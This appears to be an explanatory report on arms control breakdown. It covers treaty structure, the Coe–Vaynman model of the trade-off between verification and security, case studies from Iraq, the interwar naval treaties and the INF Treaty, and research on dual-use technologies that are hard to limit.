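# Technological change and shifting power as causes of arms control breakdown

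## What is an arms control agreement, and how can one break down?

In an arms control agreement, states, usually rivals, agree to limit the number, type, testing or placement of their weapons. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed on ratios for their battleships. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, capped their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and eventually their warheads. Most of the major agreements have since ended. New START, the last one to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

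The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which the analyst Michael Krepon quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that even potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. An agreement requires only that each state, friendly or not, expect to do better inside it than outside it. But what a state expects to get by leaving (its outside option) can change after it signs.

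Donald Brennan, who edited another volume on the subject in the same year, proposed the stricter test that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing armament policies by more than the controls themselves add. Inspection, for example, adds a hazard because inspectors may learn more than whether the other side is complying.

### What states want from an agreement

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer sorted governments' reasons for signing these agreements into disarmament, stability and advantage, and traced each to a belief about what causes wars. People who blame arms makers, and the habits of thought they spread, want disarmament, which means fewer weapons and weaker institutions behind them. People who blame particular weapons want stability, so they would limit the arms that reward striking first and leave alone those that help a defender or guarantee retaliation. People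 who blame particular states want advantage, which means holding down an aggressive rival's forces while keeping their own side ahead. Maurer took this last aim seriously, because an unequal treaty can prevent a war if the military superiority of peaceful states deters aggressors.

Successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and fortified bases, which made attack across the Pacific harder. It also held Japan to 60 percent of the naval strength of either the United States or Britain. Maurer similarly saw the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as a bargain that people with quite different aims could support.

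Mixed motives make a treaty easier to negotiate, but they may make it fragile later, because its supporters differ on how long it should last. Supporters of disarmament tend to regard each treaty as a step towards having fewer weapons. Supporters of stability want a permanent settlement and generally think revising it is a mistake. A government that signed to gain an advantage has little reason to stay in the treaty once that advantage is gone.

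### The weapons

Most of the major agreements since 1972 concern nuclear weapons. Strategic weapons have the range to reach one superpower from the other's territory or submarines. They are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Shorter-range weapons are called nonstrategic. Both superpowers deployed thousands of these to support troops in the field, including mines, artillery, missiles and gravity bombs (Woolf 2006, *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*).

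A ballistic missile burns its engines early in the flight and then coasts along an arc. A cruise missile flies under power through the air, like a small pilotless aircraft. A MIRV is a missile carrying several warheads that can each strike a different target, in some cases as far as 1,500 kilometres apart, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Land-based MIRVs are tempting targets because destroying one missile destroys all its warheads. A state's second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could still reach the attacker. Missile submarines on patrol often form its core because they are hard to track.

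### The parts of a treaty

New START (2010), whose formal title begins *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, has all the main parts of a modern arms control agreement. Its protocol contains the definitions, and its third article names the types of missile and bomber that each side had at signature. The definitions determine which weapons a treaty covers. The United States Department of State's *Definitions Annex START Treaty*, which is part of the earlier START I (1991), defines a ballistic missile as a weapon-delivery vehicle with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path". A weapon that flies some other way for most of its path is therefore not a ballistic missile under that definition.

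New START limited each party to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Within those totals, each side could choose its own mix and replace old weapons with new ones. Limits can also be unequal. The 1972 Interim Agreement, one of two agreements produced by the SALT I talks, stopped new construction of ICBM launchers when the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union 1,618. When the US Congress approved it, Congress also required equal limits in every later agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022), a catalogue of treaties prepared for Congress.

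A limit means little without a counting rule, which sets how many units each weapon adds to the total. New START counted the warheads actually carried on each deployed missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of its load. Sixty bombers with ten bombs each would have counted as 60 warheads, though they carried 600. START I's ceiling of 6,000 "attributed" warheads similarly allowed 8,000 or 9,000 real ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rules also set when a treaty begins to apply to a new weapon. New START applied to an ICBM when it first left the factory, though the ICBM added to the missile and warhead totals only once deployed. The treaty applied to a silo when workers first installed and closed its door.

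Each side then has to check the other. Unilateral monitoring relies on a state's own satellites, sensors and spies; treaties call the lawful technical part "national technical means". New START barred the parties from interfering with these means or hiding weapons from them, though it exempted ordinary cover at ICBM bases. Cooperative monitoring needs the monitored state's help. Under New START, this consisted of a shared database, notifications of changes, exchanges of missile test-flight data, and up to eighteen inspections a year. At bases, inspectors checked the number of warheads on deployed missiles. At other sites they confirmed, among other things, that the owner had eliminated or converted a weapon.

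No monitoring system catches every violation. The Congressional Research Service wrote that a determined cheater could probably conceal some violations of START I, and that the aim of monitoring was to detect the militarily significant ones. The most serious danger is breakout, a rapid move, secret or open, from compliance to a militarily important advantage.

Parties to a treaty take disputes and unexpected developments to a consultative body, a joint standing commission that settles questions about carrying out the treaty and may agree on technical changes. Under New START, this body was the Bilateral Consultative Commission. A party that believed a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging had the right to raise the question there, but the article granting this right did not oblige the other side to accept a limit. Formal amendments had to go through the same procedures as the original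 treaty, including ratification.

The last provisions set out how the agreement can end. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in full. Either party could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing state had to describe those events, but it alone judged whether they were grave enough.

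### Forms of breakdown

An arms control agreement breaks down when it ends or loses its practical effect through withdrawal, suspension, violation, expiry without a successor, or loss of relevance. A related kind of failure occurs when negotiations never produce a treaty. In March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III with 2,000 to 2,500 warheads a side, but the United States would not proceed until START II entered into force, and it never did. Both legislatures approved START II, but the Russian legislature made its entry into force depend on US approval of several agreements related to missile defence. Clinton expected the Senate to reject these agreements and never submitted them.

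An agreement can also stay in force but lose its relevance. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union soon followed, so both could stay within the freeze while the number of warheads climbed.

Violations are harder for outsiders to establish because the accused state normally denies them. Starting in 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty too.

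A state that suspends an agreement stops carrying out some or all of its duties without formally leaving, as Russia did with New START in February 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2025), Russian officials promised to observe the treaty's limits but stopped exchanging data, and the US State Department called the suspension "legally invalid". Denunciation is formal withdrawal. The standard example is the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002.

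Expiry counts as breakdown only if no successor follows. START I expired in December 2009, and the parties signed its replacement, New START, four months later. By the time New START expired in 2026, the United States had declined a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and by December there were still no negotiations.

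An agreement can go through several of these forms of breakdown in turn. The INF Treaty went from alleged violation to withdrawal, and New START went from suspension to expiry. The legal form therefore establishes when an agreement ended, but not why.

| Agreement | Dates | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922–1936 | Battleships, aircraft carriers and Pacific bases of five naval powers | Japan gave notice in 1934; the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
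| London naval treaties | 1930 and 1936 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines (1930); size and guns of ships (1936) | The 1930 limits lapsed in 1936; war overtook the later treaty in 1939 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles | Five-year term ran out; both sides went on observing it pending SALT II |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range ballistic missiles | US withdrawal |
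| SALT II | Signed 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers a side, falling to 2,250 | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty | 1987–2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrawal after charges of Russian violation |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | Signed 1990 | Tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
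| START I | Signed 1991, in force 1994–2009 | 6,000 attributed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers a side | Expired; New START followed |
| New START | Signed 2010, in force 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Russian suspension in 2023; expired without a successor |

Sources disagree about how much these limits changed. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) credits START I with removing roughly 80% of the strategic nuclear weapons then in existence. The Congressional Research Service judged that the Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much, and valued them partly as a channel of communication. It also noted that President George W. Bush at first intended to reduce US forces without a treaty. Some of the reductions after the Cold War would therefore probably have happened anyway.

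### Three explanations and their rivals

One explanation for why arms control agreements break down, and why they are rare, is the transparency–security trade-off, in which the monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. This trade-off was present to some extent in the last years of START I, when some Americans opposed prolonging its monitoring because parts of it had begun to interfere with US strategic weapons and missile defence programmes.

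New technology can also undermine an arms control agreement. Negotiators write limits for the weapons they know, and the definitions or counting rules may not cover weapons developed later.

An arms control agreement can also break down when power shifts between states. A state that has grown stronger may want better terms, and its rival may doubt that it will keep the old ones. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power or incentives change. A state outside the agreement can also grow too important to leave out. China signed none of the US–Russian nuclear treaties, and in 2024 the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

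The main rival explanations for breakdown are cheating, poor relations and domestic politics, and all are plausible. The United States broke off strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China dropped its talks with the United States after a single meeting in 2023, citing US arms for Taiwan. Domestic politics can also block a treaty in the United States, where it needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

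Each possible cause should produce different evidence. If new weapons are the cause, a treaty should become less effective even while both sides comply and relations are good. If shifting power is the cause, the trouble should start with a state that has gained or lost power, or with one that never signed. If the obstacle is what inspections would expose, governments should resist them even where they could accept the limits. If poor relations are the cause, disputes over unrelated matters should stop talks regardless of the weapons or the balance of power.

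In actual cases the traces overlap, and SALT II has most of them. Its critics argued that large Soviet missiles could carry far more warheads than American ones under the same limit on launchers, and the Soviet build-up was continuing. Iranian militants had taken American hostages, and Senate approval was already in doubt. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration. The invasion determined when SALT II failed, but the treaty might well have failed without it.

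## Why do rivals so rarely agree to limit arms?

Most arms races never produce an agreement that could break down. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on defeated states. Even by this broad count, such agreements are only somewhat more common than wars between states. Arming, by contrast, goes on almost everywhere, all the time. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, or 2.2 percent of its output.

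Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the rarity of arms control as a puzzle. A state arms because greater strength lets it get better terms from a rival. But if both sides can foresee where an arms race would leave them, they could agree on those terms at the start and save the money they would have spent on weapons. War is puzzling for the same reason, but it is rarer than arming.

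Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which what inspectors learn while verifying an agreement could help their own side win a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete. Nobody can inspect a government's resolve, but inspectors can see missiles and factories, so a state can prove it is not building them by letting its rival look. With enough inspectors in enough places, the rival would detect cheating immediately, and neither side would have to trust the other. Fear of cheating alone therefore doesn't explain why states refuse inspection even when they would accept the limits.

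### A model of arming and monitoring

Coe and Vaynman model the argument as a game between two states, in which state B can arm and state A watches. The two dispute something divisible, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either offers a division or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to cooperative monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection ends the game in conflict. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in new arms. If the investment fails, B has to try again. If it succeeds, both sides know at once, because B has an incentive to advertise its new strength, and A must offer better terms from then on. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and watch each other, with similar results.

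Without a deal, B invests, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or arms of its own. B also keeps inspectors out because their findings would help A in a conflict, not to hide its programme, which A already expects.

Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it a better division than it would otherwise get. If A catches B investing, both return to what they would have done without a deal. Suppose first that A relies on unilateral monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's second proposition is that a deal is then possible if and only if

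δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: the present worth of one unit of benefit next period | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.10, then 0.20 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not succeeded | Unknown |
| S | Surplus: what the two sides together save by making a deal | 1.5 |
| G | B's gain from arming successfully, compared with what it gets if A catches and punishes it | 6 |
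| k | Cost to B of one period's investment | 0.1 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the most B can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B stands to lose the reward A gives it for complying, which cannot exceed S because A would then do better with no deal. B loses this reward if its investment succeeds, since everyone then sees the new arms, or if the investment fails and A detects it.

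The values in the table are illustrative. When λ is 0.10, B's temptation is 0.95 × 0.10 × 6 − 0.1, or 0.47, and the deal holds if A would detect at least about 26 percent of failed attempts. This minimum detection rate is called the transparency floor. If a new production method doubles λ to 0.20 and the other values stay fixed, B's temptation rises to 1.04 and the floor rises to about 66 percent. A country whose satellites and spies would detect 40 percent of failed attempts could have relied on them before the change but not after it.

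Inspections can raise τ above the floor. If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, Coe and Vaynman show, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation. But an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Let W(τ) be what A can expect from a conflict when B has opened itself enough to give a detection rate of τ. A deal with inspections must then meet a second condition:

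1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here N is what B can expect once it has armed, V is what it can expect without a deal, and the right-hand side is the total the two states can divide, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. A could break the deal by exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and B could break it by expelling them and arming openly. The deal has to give each state at least as much as it would get by breaking it, and if those two amounts add up to more than the total, no division can satisfy both. Because W rises with τ, there is a highest level of openness that B can safely allow, called the security ceiling.

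Suppose that in the example security permits a detection rate of at most 0.5. If the floor is 0.26, the parties can choose any rate between the two, but if it rises to 0.66, no rate meets both conditions and the deal is lost. Keeping the ceiling at 0.5 understates the problem, because λ also appears in the second condition. A state that can arm faster gains more by expelling the inspectors, so the ceiling falls as the floor rises.

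The same conditions that make deals rare can therefore make existing ones fragile. Coe and Vaynman did not develop this point. The values in their game never change, so a deal that is possible at the start lasts for ever. In practice, a quicker route to a weapon raises λ, and a more decisive weapon raises G. Smaller or more mobile weapons lower τ, and new ways of exploiting inspection data raise W. Any of these changes can push the floor above the ceiling after the parties have signed.

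Their claim that harmless inspections could always rescue a deal also assumes that each period is short, so that B makes only modest progress before A can react. In the example, once λ passes about 0.27, even certain detection would not deter B. If a state could complete a decisive breakout before its rival had time to respond, better inspections would not save the agreement.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to see and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow, hard to disguise, and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is small in scale and can pass for ordinary explosives testing on any of many military bases, so inspectors must visit far more sensitive places to check it. Dual-use technology also increases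 the minimum access inspectors need, because they must look harder to tell civilian from military work. A secretive state whose army runs the relevant sites has more to lose from a visit than a state with a free press and civilian-owned plants. Coe and Vaynman apply this reasoning to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases that the United States might one day want to bomb, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

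### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It set up a body of inspectors, UNSCOM, to check most of the disarmament. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. In Coe and Vaynman's view, the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end programmes that no longer existed. A deal in which Iraq proved its disarmament and escaped sanctions and invasion would have left both countries better off.

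The United States had reason to suspect Iraq even without direct evidence. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War and still had the scientists to start again. It had hidden much of its work from American intelligence, and for years it hid most of its biological programme from inspectors, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. When US agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear and biological weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. They knew Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

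Iraq could accept only limited inspection, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security, and captured tapes record him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

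In 1996 the head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, sought a compromise by agreeing on special rules for access to sites that Iraq considered sensitive. According to the Washington Institute, a research organisation, the United States and other allies complained that the rules were a concession to Baghdad. In principle, an outside monitor can remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy by reporting only whether a state has complied. The Iraqi case weakens the case for this approach, because one party's spies had joined the monitor's staff.

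*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter that also draws on the captured records, instead traces Iraq's defiance to a belief that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received nothing, "not even a piece of bread". Iraq also feared that inspections would help its enemies choose targets and undermine the regime, but according to the chapter this fear is a strong explanation mainly from the late 1990s, once Washington had made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes leaders who could not win relief either by admitting more or by denying it, and who also struggled to control their subordinates.

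These accounts are consistent with the trade-off explaining why Iraq kept inspectors out of particular sites. But they weaken Coe and Vaynman's larger claim that, without the trade-off, the United States would have been satisfied that Iraq had disarmed and the war would not have happened. That claim assumes the American government would have left a disarmed Saddam in power, and historians disagree about whether it would have. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion.

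### The great powers between the wars

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never their armies or air forces, though they discussed limiting all three. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on it. The British Admiralty advised in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships and the size of their guns. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might go unnoticed, because it expected to detect large ones. The naval treaties therefore contained no inspections.

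Armies and air forces were harder to check from outside. Conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men it could mobilise quickly, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, and the powers knew it from experience. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French admitted that the supervision had worked. France insisted on similar inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces.

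Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. US officials similarly worried that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

The British case does not fit the model exactly. In the model, B fears that A will use what it learns against B. Exposure was also the obstacle for Britain, but its ministers were thinking partly of France, which they had promised under the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to defend against German attack. If French inspectors discovered how small a force Britain could send, France would stop believing the promise.

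In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little evidence, from conference transcripts and British and American papers, that the pattern arose because governments tried to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and they never agreed on a definition. Monitoring explains less about why the naval limits ended, since battleships were as easy to see in 1936 as in 1922. Coe and Vaynman point instead to political change in Germany and Japan.

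### The superpowers

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but raise "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". It also assessed which side would gain more from the incidental information, and recommended limits on inspection even though only inspection could assure Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union acknowledged the same conflict in a disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1959. That year it also accepted inspections in Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty, where they posed no threat to its other military secrets, so its refusals elsewhere were not simply a matter of principle.

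Coe and Vaynman then compare failed negotiations with later, successful ones on similar weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials privately doubted them too, because inspectors checking missile warheads might learn how the warheads were designed to get past defences. But without inspectors the United States could not have verified the freeze. By the time of the SALT I agreements in 1972, the United States had satellites that could reliably photograph missile silos and submarines, and it dropped its demand for inspections.

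The military balance had changed as well as the satellites. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind, as Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote. By 1972 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States. The Soviet Union could therefore have rejected one freeze and accepted the other because of its relative strength, regardless of what satellites could monitor. The best evidence for the monitoring explanation is what the negotiators chose to limit. The 1964 proposal concerned missiles, which satellites could not count reliably, while SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count.

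The INF Treaty is the best documented case. The Soviet SS-20 missile could reach targets across much of Europe, and the American Pershing II threatened the leadership in Moscow, both with very little warning. The missiles' mobile launchers could move at night, so satellites could not verify a ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, arguing that the inspectors would study its other weapons.

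As an agreement became more likely, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, including stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. They nicknamed the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

One Soviet factory was especially hard to monitor because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow, and the two missiles had identical first stages. Opening every canister that left the plant would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, began working on specific designs for monitoring factory gates in 1986. A kind of X-ray scanner at the exit solved the problem by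 measuring the second stage, where the missiles differed, without opening the canister. The United States now asked for permanent monitoring at only one Soviet plant and accepted that it might miss some violations. In the model's terms, the scanner increased detection while revealing little more that the other side could exploit.

Soviet views changed as well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would reveal how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they had come to think the military was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment, and they applied the same reasoning to missiles. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access to the inside of missile factories, while the Americans wanted inspectors to stay outside the gates. Verification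 was the main issue still open in the last weeks before the signing in December 1987, and the most contentious question was which American sites to exclude. The final treaty provided for inspections to confirm the initial declarations, the destruction of missiles and the closure of sites. It also allowed short-notice visits and permanent monitoring at one factory on each side.

### How much the cases prove

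Coe and Vaynman write that the arms races in these three settings "account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries", measured by inflation-adjusted military spending. The theory therefore does not rest on minor disputes, but the figure does not show how much of this spending the trade-off caused. Finding that out would require estimating how much the rivals would have saved under the deals they failed to make. Much of the money would probably still have gone to forces that no proposed treaty covered. The same cases also need not make up 40 percent of failed negotiations, since a single contest between superpowers can involve more spending than dozens of regional ones.

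Coe and Vaynman's choice of cases also limits what they can prove. They picked settings that differ in period, weapons and type of state, and for Iraq and the interwar years they considered nearly the whole range of possible deals. For the Cold War, which had many more possible deals, they examined two pairs of negotiations in detail. A random sample of rivalries might contain more cases in which the rivals never discussed inspectors.

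The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an awkward case for the theory that rivals rarely limit arms because adequate monitoring would expose too much of their own defences. States signed it even though it has no inspection system and weapons laboratories are hard to distinguish from vaccine plants by satellite. The Soviet Union then violated it on an enormous scale. The US response to the discovery of the Soviet programme fits the theory better. In 1991, the United States opposed stronger monitoring, primarily to protect its own biodefence work.

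A defender of the theory could reply that the signatories saw little military value in biological weapons and so expected little temptation to cheat. That is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the method. Coe and Vaynman judge the theory's main quantities (the temptation to cheat, the quality of monitoring and the danger of exposure) largely from what leaders and officials believed. If a deal succeeds, it is easy to conclude afterwards that the leaders must have thought the risks were small.

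Public statements are particularly unreliable. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. Private records, such as the British cabinet papers and Saddam's tapes, are better evidence because the speakers had less reason to posture. But they leave the INF case ambiguous, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks, and a leader who already wanted an agreement had good reason to decide that inspections were harmless. The scanner is stronger evidence, since it changed what inspectors could learn regardless of what anyone wanted.

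Rivals may also fail to agree because they do not want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that monitoring can become the obstacle only once both sides are open to an agreement, and that today's great powers are not. Their leaders have experienced nothing like the Cuban Missile Crisis to convince them that failure could be catastrophic. They also worry that seeming eager will weaken their position on other issues. A Russian official who wants to revive nuclear arms control has to overcome colleagues who would rather hold it back as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, similarly criticises analysts who treat arms control mainly as a technical way to stabilise deterrence and neglect the quality of political relations between the leading countries.

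Weisiger objects that the model leaves out obstacles to bargaining. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know the value of a deal and of a conflict, and that they can easily divide any surplus from a deal. Real negotiators do not know how badly the other side wants an agreement, and either may hold out for better terms until the chance has passed. The states can then miss a deal that would benefit both, even where monitoring is easy.

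Coe and Vaynman partly answer the political explanations. They argue that American hawks and doves disagreed mainly about how likely and how dangerous Soviet cheating was, so if inspections had been harmless, the government could have adopted whatever level of inspection the hawks demanded. Some people want arms control to secure an advantage, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes, and Coe and Vaynman reply that even they should prefer to gain superiority cheaply. The first argument works for opponents whose real concern is cheating, but not for those who object to any bargain with the enemy. The second works only if a rival will agree in writing to be weaker.

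Hostility alone does not rule out a deal, however. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while relations were tense, and SALT I during a period of détente. Vaynman proposes in her 2026 book that domestic political upheaval helps determine when rivals try to negotiate. A state that is sure its enemy would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If a new leader or a domestic crisis on the other side makes the state less sure, a deal with intrusive inspections becomes a risk worth taking. Where rivals already expected restraint from each other, the same uncertainty leads them to put an informal understanding in writing, with only light monitoring.

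On this account, each side's doubts about the other may have helped produce the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out what Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's own advisers met him in Miami to settle the remaining issues in the draft treaty. Verification topped their list, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate.

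## Which technologies are hardest to limit?

The transparency–security trade-off is severe for some weapons and mild for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to how a technology's military uses relate to its civilian ones. Every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone does not rule out an agreement. They argue that the prospects for agreement depend on how easily a rival can tell the two uses apart and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

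Distinguishability is the ease of telling military from civilian activity, and Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical difference. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas some lethal microbes also have peaceful uses and are too small to see. The second is the development pathway. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a weapons programme can follow the civilian route almost to the end. The third is the deployment pattern, which helps when states keep weapons and civilian equipment in different places. The superpowers, for example, put missiles in remote underground silos but launched spacecraft from well-known centres. The fourth is the speed of conversion. If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes months, a rival has time to notice.

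Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread. Integration affects how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Someone inspecting a commercial factory for banned armed drones might also learn the weak points of other military drones, trade secrets about power systems, or which plants to bomb in a war. Nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so a visit to one reveals little about tanks or ships. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

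In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability raises the minimum transparency needed to verify an agreement, and high integration lowers the maximum transparency a state can accept without endangering its security. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems the "dead zone", where they expect almost every agreement to fail.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
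|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970; satellites before 1970. Few obstacles to monitoring. Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | Ships, aircraft, tanks, artillery. States avoid or restrict inspections. Agreements in 16 of 16 episodes, 3 of them imposed on defeated states |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range missiles before 1970. States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them. Agreements in 3 of 6 episodes | The dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, motor vehicles. Agreement in 1 of 5 episodes |

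### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They started from existing lists of military innovations and critical technologies, then checked their own list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They wrote a case study of each technology, graded its distinguishability as high or low, and graded its integration separately for the armed forces and the economy. Where a technology's attributes conflicted, they judged which mattered most. Five technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

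Vaynman and Volpe left out components, support systems and means of production, such as semiconductors, railways and industrial machinery. They explain in their online appendix that most of these would fall in the dead zone. No treaty limits them, but states had little reason to want one, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

States reached agreements in all 18 episodes with distinguishable technology, but in only 4 of the 11 with indistinguishable technology. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

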